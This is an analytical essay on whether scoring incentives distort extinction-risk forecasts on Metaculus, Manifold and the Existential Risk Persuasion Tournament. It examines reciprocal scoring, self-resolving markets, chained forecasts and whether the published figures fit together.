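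They also simulated a contest of ten Yes/No questions. The most successful contestants were skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and moved their answer to 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled people who reported honestly reached the top five less often than the unskilled, whose wild guesses were sometimes right. Luck matters less with more questions, and in the numerical contest the incentive to distort a forecast was much weaker after about ten questions.

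Forecasters still compete for rank under Metaculus's current prize formula. Good Judgment recruits Superforecasters from the top 2% of users on its public site, and the title brings prestige and can help a career. Forecasters who enter many contests can also publicize the ones they won and not mention the rest.

However, prizes for accuracy should not push extinction forecasts up. A bold forecast helps a contestant only if the surprising outcome happens and the contest continues, and extinction would end the contest. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% does not help much either, because it gains less than one Peer point if humanity survives. Someone who wants to gamble for a prize would do better to choose a question near 50%.

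Public attention works differently, because people can win it today. In September 2026, a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon set off a public argument about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers gave odds of 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher for an AI catastrophe. A forecast of 1% would hardly have made news. People who want attention therefore have a reason to give high odds, though many of those who did so surely believed them.

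### Anonymity and candor

There are good reasons to think that status has only a small effect on forecasting sites. Many Metaculus users go by pseudonyms, and the community prediction does not show who forecast what, so a forecast can do little for its author's standing. Forecasters also tend to say little in public. When Sempere and Lawsen checked the ten highest-ranked Metaculus users, eight had commented on no more than 16% of the questions they forecast on.

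But a pseudonym can have a reputation too, and some people want to seem clever or sensible even to themselves. The American Survey of Professional Forecasters hides who made each forecast so that people can say what they believe. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an analysis by Stark showing that its participants still face incentives similar to those in surveys that publish names.

Honesty can also improve a forecaster's standing. Sempere and Lawsen describe Metaculus and Good Judgment Open as healthy communities that frown on people who pursue accuracy at other forecasters' expense. Soares argues that listeners take a speaker more seriously when the speaker treats AI danger as an obvious threat instead of an embarrassing belief. He is an advocate and bases this on his own conversations, not a controlled test, but it makes sense that people respect someone who states an unpopular view plainly.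 The XPT participant whose forecast was 22% said afterward that the tournament's much lower results had hardly affected their view, and that they would now go higher, probably into the 30s.

People speaking under their own names are less free to say what they think. In one online discussion, an AI researcher at a large company acknowledged that podcast listeners might draw wrong conclusions if they assumed the researcher was fully speaking their mind. The researcher considered this a real drawback, but one worth accepting. Such a researcher could enter an honest estimate under a pseudonym and still sound more cautious in an interview.

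### Recent surveys

Recent surveys show that stated probabilities vary widely between groups, but they don't show that social pressure is the cause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that before the event, the median audience member chose the 40–60% range for the chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%.

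Loyalty to a worried community could explain part of this gap, but so could several other differences. The audience chose to attend an event on the subject. Its survey was worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of asking for a number. AI also advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. They might have worried more if they had known the arguments. But people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety, and those who study it tend to meet others who are worried, so self-selection and social pressure would produce the same pattern.

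An experiment could separate them. A platform could tell a random half of its forecasters that their names would appear beside their extinction forecasts, and promise the other half that nobody would ever see which forecasts were theirs. With enough people in each half, any sizable gap between the two medians would have to come from forecasters expecting to be identified.

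## Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

A platform that rewards forecasters before the outcome is known has to score them on something else, and other people's forecasts are available immediately. Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 schemes of this kind in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. He groups global catastrophe with bankruptcy, since a bankrupt firm cannot pay the people who predicted its failure.

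Suppose two teams estimate the probability of extinction by 2100. A week later, the organizer pays each forecaster according to how close their estimate came to the other team's median. Whatever the forecasters believe about 2100, they are almost certain to be alive next week, so *w* equals *v* and they no longer have an incentive to report zero.

But this method scores forecasters against the other team's opinion instead of the truth. If the penalty is the squared distance between a forecaster's report and the other team's median, the forecaster does best by reporting the median they expect. Someone who believes the risk is 10% and expects the other team to say 2% should report 2%. The scheme produces honest forecasts only if people expect the other team to agree with them.

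Squared distance also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If the prize is $100 minus $100 times the squared distance, a forecaster who says 2% when the other team says 1% loses one cent.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring depends on choosing the right forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends recruiting people with strong track records and splitting them into teams that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if everyone expects the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

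Other answers could become Schelling points too. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If all three choose the same one of these numbers, they win, and nobody gains by switching alone.

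The lazy answers stop working if Anna always does the serious work and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does. They then have to work out what a careful person would say. The argument also assumes that everyone who does the work expects other careful people to reach the same answer, which is reasonable for next month's oil price but much less so for extinction.

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which each forecaster has a private estimate of the true answer and cares partly about being right and partly about matching the average of the others. Forecasters in the model do best by reporting their private estimates. But the model assumes that they start with no shared view, so every answer seems equally likely to them before they look at any evidence. Forecasters on an extinction question can usually see a published figure before they start.

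The result changes if forecasters share a starting estimate. Suppose everyone knows a public estimate of 2%, one forecaster's private evidence alone suggests 10%, and the two are equally reliable. That forecaster therefore believes the probability is 6%. They expect the others' private evidence to average 6%, but also expect the others to lean toward the public 2%. The table shows the forecaster's best report if everyone reasons this way.

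| Weight on matching others, compared with being right | Best report |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| Equal | 4.7% |
| Ten times as much | 2.7% |
| Only matching matters | 2.0% |

A bigger prize therefore makes people work harder on the question but also moves their reports closer to what everybody already knew. Lehmann illustrates the problem with a game in which two players win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx is more likely to win by writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

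Karger and colleagues expect large teams to reduce this problem. They imagine a forecaster who has read a useful article in a language few people know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so the forecaster should use the article. However, one person finding it does not move the team's median unless that person also convinces enough teammates.

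Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams anonymous, monitoring discussions, and scoring people against several teams instead of one.

### Testing it on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 1,284 online participants, after excluding people who rushed or failed basic checks. The participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and COVID cases in India. For each, they gave a central estimate and four other points showing how uncertain they were.

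The researchers told one group that the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. They told a second group that the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery.

| Group | People | Median error, central estimates | Median error, all five points | Median time |
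|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. On the central estimates, which the researchers had named in advance as their main measure, reciprocal scoring was slightly worse than scoring on outcomes, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.40). On all five points together, it was significantly worse (*p* = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring was better than the control group on both measures.

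This is good evidence that people will work to predict a panel of experts. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring in general, because the superforecasters on the panel competed for prizes based on what happened on 30 June, although the reciprocal group was told that panel members would be scored on matching each other. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting people much more skilled than themselves, so they may have treated the panel as a close stand-in for the truth. They might have been less honest if they had been predicting a group like their own.

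No panel can compete for prizes that depend on whether humanity goes extinct, so an extinction tournament would lack the link to real outcomes that this experiment had.

In a second study in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted American COVID deaths in 2020 and 2021. They also predicted how many people would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Nobody could check most of these answers, because the government would not adopt every policy. The forecasters took part for two weeks, working alone for the first four days, and earned more the closer their forecasts were to the other team's medians.

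The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year. Some of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, fits later research. But several later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

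The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check, and they were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Since the bonus depended only on the other team's forecasts, nobody lost money for being wrong.

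Afterward, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes had not, though on average their reports differed from their beliefs by only about 15%. Seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even where it might be inaccurate, and four had adjusted for a bias they expected in the other team. Both strategies are sensible ways to win under reciprocal scoring and would be equally sensible on an extinction question.

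Both studies used quantities with plenty of recent data. A study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues may be the closest test to an extinction question. Lehmann reports that in that study, scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did. But the events were ordinary, and none would have prevented the forecasters from collecting their rewards.

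Lehmann also describes a less encouraging experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which online workers played a simple game that paid them for matching each other's reports. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest. Being honest took no effort in that game, so a flat fee might do worse on questions that need research.

A simpler approach is to tell people that they will earn the most by telling the truth. In many studies of the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scheme that rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted, researchers did this without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and finds that it works well. In one study, people who would not have to pay said they would donate 77% of their earnings. People who did have to pay gave 44%, and those told that honesty would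 earn them the most said 47%.

Metaculus's advice to forecast honestly may work similarly. However, Lehmann warns that people may stop trusting such assurances if they find out the assurances are not quite true, and any forecaster who thinks about how an extinction question is scored can find this out.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT applied reciprocal scoring to forecasts about extinction. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for four months in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but another account reverses the two numbers.

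Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's arguments and could update again. The organizers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A call for people who had studied existential risk listed a commitment of at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

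The organizers scored forecasts against outcomes for questions due to resolve within about two years. For longer-range questions, including those on extinction, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own probabilities and separately predicted what other participants would say. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock and his co-authors had proposed pairing questions in this way, which they called *shadowing*, so that forecasters could get feedback within days on questions that would take decades to resolve. They acknowledged that the feedback would concern "only intersubjective truth", meaning what other people think.

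Asking for both numbers let a participant who believed 10% and expected others to say 2% enter both honestly. But the reciprocal reward was for predicting others' answers, so participants received no direct reward for their own probability of extinction. The published medians are therefore much like a poll of well-informed people who had spent four months on the subject.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
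|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The answer that a reciprocal reward favors depends heavily on whom forecasters have to predict. On the first question, a tournament that paid people for matching the superforecasters would reward an answer of 1%, while one that paid them for matching the experts would reward 6%. For AI, the rewarded answers would differ by a factor of eight.

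In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the organizers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. So Bob and Charlie could not have relied on careful people all reaching the same answer. The organizers think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views when there was little risk of an embarrassing result. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. A reciprocal reward penalizes that mistake but would not show whether they were wrong about AI.

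Forecasters may also have put in too little effort. Someone who worked the minimum time stated in the recruitment call and answered all 172 questions would have had only 13 to 17 minutes for each, including reading other people's arguments. The biology expert who went along with the group on AI had little reason to work harder on those questions, since copying the group's forecast is also a good way to predict it.

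By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially.

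Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate only where change was fast.

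The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks, so readers cannot use the short-range results to choose between the estimates of 1% and 6%. Even when many more questions have resolved, a person's accuracy on hydrogen prices may be a poor guide to their judgment about extinction.

### Markets that resolve themselves

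Reciprocal scoring needs a panel of forecasters. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that uses its own last forecast as the answer.

Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, enters a probability and leaves. After every forecast there is a small fixed chance that the market ends, so nobody knows who will be last. The organizer then pays each person for how much closer they brought the market to the final forecast. If the previous forecast was *q*₀, the new one is *q* and the final one is *r*, the payment is

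*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

For example, suppose one unit of this score is worth M1,000 and someone moves the forecast from 2% to 5%. They gain about M7 if the market ends at 4% and lose about M12 if it ends at 2%. The organizer could run the same market with shares, so that each Yes share would pay M0.04 if the final forecast were 4%.

The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because someone near the end could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster, who reads their forecast and may believe it. Anyone whose pay depends on the final forecast is then followed by at least *k* other people. If all those people bring new evidence, that evidence far outweighs the effect of one false report. With a flat fee for the last 10 people and a 2% chance of ending after each forecast, the market would last for 50 forecasts on average.

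*k* must be larger when each person's evidence is less informative. Suppose each forecaster sees one sign, either alarming or reassuring. If the sign is alarming 72% of the time when extinction is coming and 28% of the time when it is not, then by the paper's formula 59 further forecasters are enough to bring a person's expectation of the final forecast within 0.1 percentage points of their own belief. If the two figures are 57% and 43%, 502 are needed. Evidence about extinction is probably closer to the weaker case, and on a question where the published figure is about 1%, an error much larger than 0.1 points would matter.

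One advantage of the market over simple matching is that forecasters earn nothing if they all repeat the previous forecast, because nobody has improved on it. Under simple matching, Anna, Bob and Charlie could all win the full prize by saying zero.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof has five assumptions:

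- Forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, and everyone knows this.
- They have a common prior, so they would all give the same probability if they had the same evidence.
- Different evidence always leads to different forecasts, so that people can work out what earlier forecasters knew.
- Once the true answer is given, one person's evidence says nothing further about another's.
- Everyone has at least a little evidence, and nobody's is overwhelming.

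Extinction questions badly violate the second assumption. By a theorem of Robert Aumann, rational people with a common prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. The XPT's superforecasters and experts knew they disagreed about AI and continued to disagree. Either they were not fully rational or they started from different priors, and the proof does not hold in either case.

The independence assumption is doubtful too. People who forecast extinction tend to read the same essays and see the same published estimates. If an influential essay contains a mistake, 500 people who relied on it will repeat the mistake, and adding more of its readers will not correct it.

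A more basic objection is that the actual outcome never settles the market. In an ordinary market, traders who push the price to the wrong level lose when the outcome is known. Here they lose only if later forecasters disagree with them. If everyone expects the final forecaster to stay close to a respectable figure, forecasters profit by reporting it, whether or not anyone believes it. The proof shows that honesty is one equilibrium, but there are others, including one in which everybody swaps the meanings of Yes and No.

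The final forecaster also receives the same fee whatever they forecast. If a campaigner moves the forecast from 2% to 50% and the market ends there, the person who earlier moved it from 2% to 5% gains M443 instead of losing M12. Random stopping makes this a gamble for the campaigner, who in the 50-forecast example has only a 2% chance of being last and an 82% chance of having their own forecast scored. They would lose about M595 if it were scored and the others had brought the market back to 2%, but a new user's free mana on Manifold would cover that.

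Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, which would reduce the harm a single campaigner could do, or giving the last *k* places to trusted people. The second option would require someone to pick a panel, and so to choose between people who say 1% and people who say 6%. Srinivasan and colleagues also say the most important next step is to test the design with real forecasters.

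### Asking what forecasters will say in five years

A platform could instead score today's forecasts against what forecasters say in five years. This is a *chained forecast*. The platform could then score those later forecasts against even later ones, and so on until the deadline.

The argument for chaining is that people should not expect their own beliefs to move in a particular direction. If someone believes the risk is 10%, they might think new evidence is equally likely to raise their estimate to 16% or lower it to 4%, which still averages 10%. If the average were 12%, they should already believe 12%. This is the law of iterated expectations. It also applies when a forecaster predicts another person's later forecast, as long as that person starts from the same prior and learns everything the forecaster knows. The forecaster's prediction is then their own estimate of the risk.

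Forecasts made five years from now will also have more authority than those of a panel next week, because they can draw on the new evidence by then. But the later forecasters may not share the prior of someone forecasting today. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 10% but expects the community to keep saying 1% would still score best by reporting 1%.

Survival bias also applies here, because the later forecast will be made only if people survive. Suppose someone puts the total risk of extinction at 10%, with 2 percentage points of it falling in the next five years. Out of 100 equally likely futures, humanity dies out within five years in 2, dies out later in 8, and survives in 90. In the first 2, nobody is left to make a forecast. Extinction still lies ahead in 8 of the other 98, so the average forecast will be 8/98, or 8.2%, rather than 10%.

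The law of iterated expectations still holds if we include the 2 lost futures with a forecast of 100%, since 2% × 100% plus 98% × 8.2% is about 10%. But a forecaster who wants to maximize their expected reward should ignore those futures and report 8.2%. In general, if *p* is the total risk and *a* is the part that falls before the later forecast, the best report is (*p* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

| Part of a 10% total risk that falls in the first five years | Best report today |
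|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| 2 points | 8.2% |
| 5 points | 5.3% |
| 9 points | 1.1% |

Everyone in the table has the same estimate of the total risk, but their reports range from 1.1% to 10%. The scheme hides most of the concern of people who think the danger is close, whose warnings are the most urgent.

Longer chains of forecasters leave out more of the risk. Suppose the 10% risk consists of 2 percentage points in each of five five-year periods, and forecasters learn nothing new except that they have survived. Suppose also that today's forecasters predict what a group will say in five years, and that group predicts what another will say five years after that. If only the last group reports its honest belief, today's forecast is 6/96, or 6.3%. It falls to 4.3% with three links, 2.2% with four, and zero with five.

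The last group also needs a reason to be honest. If the platform scores that group on the outcome and its members care only about points, they will report a zero probability of extinction, and by backward induction so will every earlier group.

The platform could try to correct the figure by adding back the missing 2 points. It would have to get that number from a separate question about extinction within five years, and forecasters could not collect a reward if that question resolved Yes either.

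Shorter gaps reduce the bias. If the 2 points are spread evenly over five years, a forecaster predicting next month's figure subtracts almost none of them and reports 9.97%. But little new evidence about extinction arrives in a month, so next month's figure will mostly reflect today's opinion.

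## Whether the published figures show a distortion

Chained forecasts and self-resolving markets are still proposals, so the quoted extinction figures come from ordinary Metaculus questions and Manifold markets. If the lack of a reward for correctly predicting extinction distorts these figures, forecasts should fall furthest below people's real beliefs when a Yes outcome would leave almost no survivors, when the question resolves soon, and among forecasters who privately think the risk is high. If the missing reward doesn't matter, the figures should match what similar people say in surveys that don't reward forecasts. Careless forecasting would produce figures that contradict each other without being consistently too high or too low.

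### Multiplying the Ragnarök figures

Almost any route to extinction by 2100 would include a 10% fall in population and then a 95% fall. Metaculus has a question on each step, so anyone can multiply the answers and compare the result with the direct forecast of 1%. In October 2025, jzima's question page also listed the figures for the 10% fall and for extinction after a near-total collapse. The figure for the middle step, the 95% fall, appears alongside Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020).

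| Step | Metaculus figure | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 33% | 413 |
| If a catastrophe occurs, it cuts the population by 95% or more | 10% | 43 |
| If the population drops below 400 million, extinction follows within 20 years | 22% | 44 |

The product is 0.33 × 0.10 × 0.22 = 0.0073, or 0.7%. Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below* (2021) has also shown 29% for the last step, which would raise the product to 1.0%. Both results agree well with the direct forecast.

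The agreement is weak evidence of honesty, because forecasters are also very unlikely to be rewarded for a correct Yes in the last two steps. If they cut their odds by the same factor on every question where a Yes would probably kill them, but not on the question about the 10% fall, reversing the cut would recover their original beliefs.

| Cut in the odds | Belief behind the direct 1% | Belief behind the chain |
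|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Threefold | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Tenfold | 9.2% | 12.8% |

The two columns are close in every row. If all the forecasters had cut their odds tenfold, their forecasts would look about as consistent as if they had all been honest.

The questions' definitions also don't quite match. Losing 95% of today's population, a little under eight billion people, would leave roughly 400 million, so the second and third questions are compatible. But the third allows 20 years for extinction to follow, which could extend to 2120, while the direct question ends in 2100. The forecasters also differed. About 1,800 contributed to the direct figure, but only 43 or 44 contributed to each of the conditional ones.

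The forecasts for other pairs of questions fit together badly. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) had a forecast of 2% from 76 people. Someone who accepted both that figure and the 1% for extinction from any cause would have to think that humans still exist in 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people. That is possible but a little odd. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post from early 2025 that compares Metaculus and Manifold figures, cites a median estimate of 4,169 for the smallest population that can sustain a wild species.

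will_aldred's question on extinction five years after AGI stood at 2% in October 2025, with 142 forecasters. If AGI arrives before 2095, any extinction within five years of it also counts for the 2100 question, so the 2100 figure should be at least about as high. It was half as high. This is the reverse of what missing rewards predict for the question with the nearer deadline.

The widest mismatch in the LessWrong post comes from a question on how existential risk depends on when AGI arrives. Metaculus forecasters put the risk at 50% if AGI came between 2025 and 2030, and gave AGI roughly a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Together these imply a 25% risk from early AGI alone. "Existential risk" usually includes a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, which explains some of the gap between 25% and 1%, but probably not all of it.

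### A chain that ends in 2030

Jack, who created the any-cause extinction market on Manifold, used Metaculus figures to argue there that a risk of more than a few percent this decade was plausible. The right-hand column keeps Jack's first three figures and replaces the last two with those Metaculus showed in autumn 2025.

| Step | Jack's figure | Last two steps updated |
|---|---|---|
| A weak form of AGI by the start of 2027 | 50% | 50% |
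| Superintelligence within three years of that | 48% | 48% |
| The transition to superintelligence goes badly | 50% | 50% |
| An AI catastrophe cuts the population by 95% or more | 75% | 30% |
| Extinction follows | 40% | 22% |
| Product | 3.6% | 0.8% |

At the time, Metaculus put extinction by 2100 at 1.4%, less than half the 3.6% that the chain gave for 2030. Jack pointed out the contradiction and told readers not to take the 3.6% too seriously. Jack had multiplied the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent, and thought that the links between the steps made the real risk much higher.

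Other problems with the chain bias its product upward. The third step comes from a question that counts a transition as good only if widely held moral ideals end up guiding the future, so a lasting dictatorship in which nobody died would count as bad. The fourth step assumes a catastrophe that has already killed a tenth of humanity. If only half of the bad transitions caused such a catastrophe, the product would drop to 1.8%. And a superintelligence built in late 2029 would have only weeks to kill everyone before the deadline.

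Updating two steps lowered the product from 3.6% to 0.8% and removed the outright contradiction with the 2100 question. Most of that change came from the fourth step. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* gave a median of 68% for it in October 2024, from 226 forecasters. By the following autumn, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) showed 30% for the same question, from 309 forecasters. The odds fell fivefold in about a year, although the reward for answering had not changed. Any distortion would have to be larger than that to be distinguishable from ordinary drift.

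### How the forecasts spread out

Gaming should produce a cluster of forecasts at the bottom of the scale, and the published figures show one. In January 2025, jzima's question had 1,285 forecasters and a median of 1%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.1% to 8%. At least a quarter of the forecasts, weighted for recency, were therefore at 0.1%, the site's minimum.

People who sincerely think extinction is next to impossible would enter the same number. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between 5 and 10 of about 160 people in the XPT entered exactly zero, depending on the question. Most of them were superforecasters. The tournament also accepted tiny numbers above zero, so its share of zeros is not comparable with the share at Metaculus's minimum. But the zeros show that some skilled forecasters give such answers when they have no points to gain.

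The number of forecasts at 0.1% limits how much outright gaming could have distorted the median. Suppose exactly a quarter of the forecasts were at 0.1%, and every one came from somebody playing for points who privately believed more than 8%. Replacing those forecasts with what the forecasters believed would raise the median from 1% to 8%. If only half of them were playing for points, the median would rise to about 3%. This calculation misses milder shading, because someone who believed 10% and reported 5% would not be among the forecasts at 0.1%.

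In October 2024, will_aldred's question had 70 forecasters, a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. Since half of them were at or below 1%, the other half must have averaged at least 25%. This higher half had the most to gain from entering 0.1%, on a question that could resolve within their lifetimes, but they didn't do it. That is evidence against gaming as a general habit, though it doesn't show how many other worried forecasters had already switched to a low forecast.

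Honest disagreement could produce most of this gap. Suppose forecasters' odds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that people are as likely to be ten times above the median odds as ten times below. With a median of 1% and an upper quartile of 8%, as on the 2100 question, the lower quartile would be 0.12%, close to the 0.1% that Metaculus showed. The mean would be about 10%, because a few forecasts of 50% or 90% raise it a lot and other forecasts can't go below 0% to offset them.

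The mean also exceeds the median when forecasts aren't scored. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median was 5%. The gap is much smaller on a question where answers have more room to fall on both sides of the median. Tamay's question on a 10% fall in population had a median of 30.0% and a mean of 36.1% in October 2024.

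Carelessness could also have raised the mean. The Metaculus slider starts at 50%, and if 17 of the 70 forecasters had left it there while everyone else entered 1%, the mean would have been about 13%. The full list of forecasts would show whether the high answers were bunched at 50% or spread out. The median and mean alone cannot distinguish these patterns, and neither figure is evidence of gaming.

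### Forecasters with better records

Metaculus has also calculated a forecast that gives more weight to people with good track records and corrects for past errors in calibration. An EA Forum user worked out the probability, implied by the Ragnarök questions, that the human population would fall by more than 95% by 2100. The community predictions gave 12.16%, and the weighted ones gave 3.66%. AI accounted for 3.39 percentage points of the weighted figure.

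The difference has two possible explanations, which point in opposite directions. Better forecasters may honestly think the danger is smaller. In the XPT, the participants who best predicted other people's views also gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. The other explanation is that people build long track records partly because they care about points, and people who care about points are the most likely to have noticed that low forecasts on extinction are safe for their scores.

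Forecasters have little reason to distort their answers about a catastrophe that most people would survive, so such a question helps to distinguish gaming from other explanations. When the community prediction for a 10% fall in population was 24%, a Metaculus staff member said that the weighted figure was lower but still above 14%. The better forecasters therefore gave a lower probability even here, by a factor of up to 1.7. On near-extinction the factor was 3.3, but that figure combines forecasts of a catastrophe, its cause and its severity. If the first step accounts for 1.7, a further factor of 1.4 on each of the other two would produce 3.3. Gaming would then explain little of the difference, although the two comparisons come from different dates.

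The community forecast has since moved by as much as the gap between it and the weighted figure, which was once much lower. Multiplying the October 2025 probabilities of a 10% fall in population (33%) and of a 95% fall after it (10%) gives 3.3%, which is now below the weighted figure. The AI route alone gives 2.7%, using AI's 27% share of catastrophes, but that share is very uncertain. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) showed the middle half of forecasts for it running from 10% to 66.6%.

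### Comparison with unrewarded answers

The Metaculus forecast for extinction by 2100 is 1%, the same as the superforecasters' median in the XPT. Both groups are mostly hobby forecasters, but only the Metaculus group stood to gain points. Taken alone, this match is the best evidence that missing rewards have not changed the Metaculus figure.

It looks less reassuring next to the figures for catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives alongside those for extinction.

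| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 33% | 1% | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 20% | 6% | 30% |

Metaculus users are far more worried than superforecasters about a catastrophe but no more worried about extinction. If they shared the superforecasters' view of how often a catastrophe kills everyone, their 33% forecast for a catastrophe would imply a 3.7% risk of extinction. With the experts' view, it would imply 10%. A shortfall only in the extinction forecast is what we would expect if forecasters were influenced by the lack of rewards when nobody survives.

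However, that explanation does not easily account for the size of the shortfall. To bring 3.7% down to 1%, a forecaster with a one in 10,000 chance of enjoying the points in 2100 would have to value them about 28,000 times as much as accuracy. Only an immediate reward could plausibly motivate a forecaster that strongly. It is at least as likely that Metaculus users really think catastrophes are common and survivable.

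The 33% may be the odd figure instead. Tamay's question had reached 35% by the end of October 2025, well above other recent estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a median probability of 10% that, by 2100, a catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports 19% from four leading AI models, which have no leaderboard ranking at stake. Metaculus's definition lets births offset deaths, so its question should, if anything, have the lower figure.

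The early reward for a Yes, which encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of survivable catastrophes, could have contributed. But on the assumptions used earlier, a forecaster would have to care about points 13 times as much as accuracy to raise a forecast from 10% to 33%. A simpler explanation is that people who choose to answer questions about the collapse of civilization tend to expect it. They also disagree widely, and in August 2025 the middle half of the forecasts on Tamay's question ranged from 10% to 60%.

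Selection bias is a problem in every comparison with a survey. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the lowest was 5%, five times the Metaculus figure for extinction. The organizers had invited people who work on these risks, and most people who think the risks are negligible work on something else. One critic of the survey guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

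The summit question was also broader, and one respondent put extinction itself below 10%. An AI safety researcher has estimated that about a quarter of AI takeovers would eventually end in literal extinction. Applying that fraction to the summit's median would give a probability of extinction of roughly 6%.

The XPT experts were also a skewed sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19%. An AI researcher who didn't take the subject seriously was unlikely to spend four months on it.

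For a proper comparison, someone would have to ask Metaculus forecasters for private, unscored estimates and set them beside the forecasts the same people had entered on the site.

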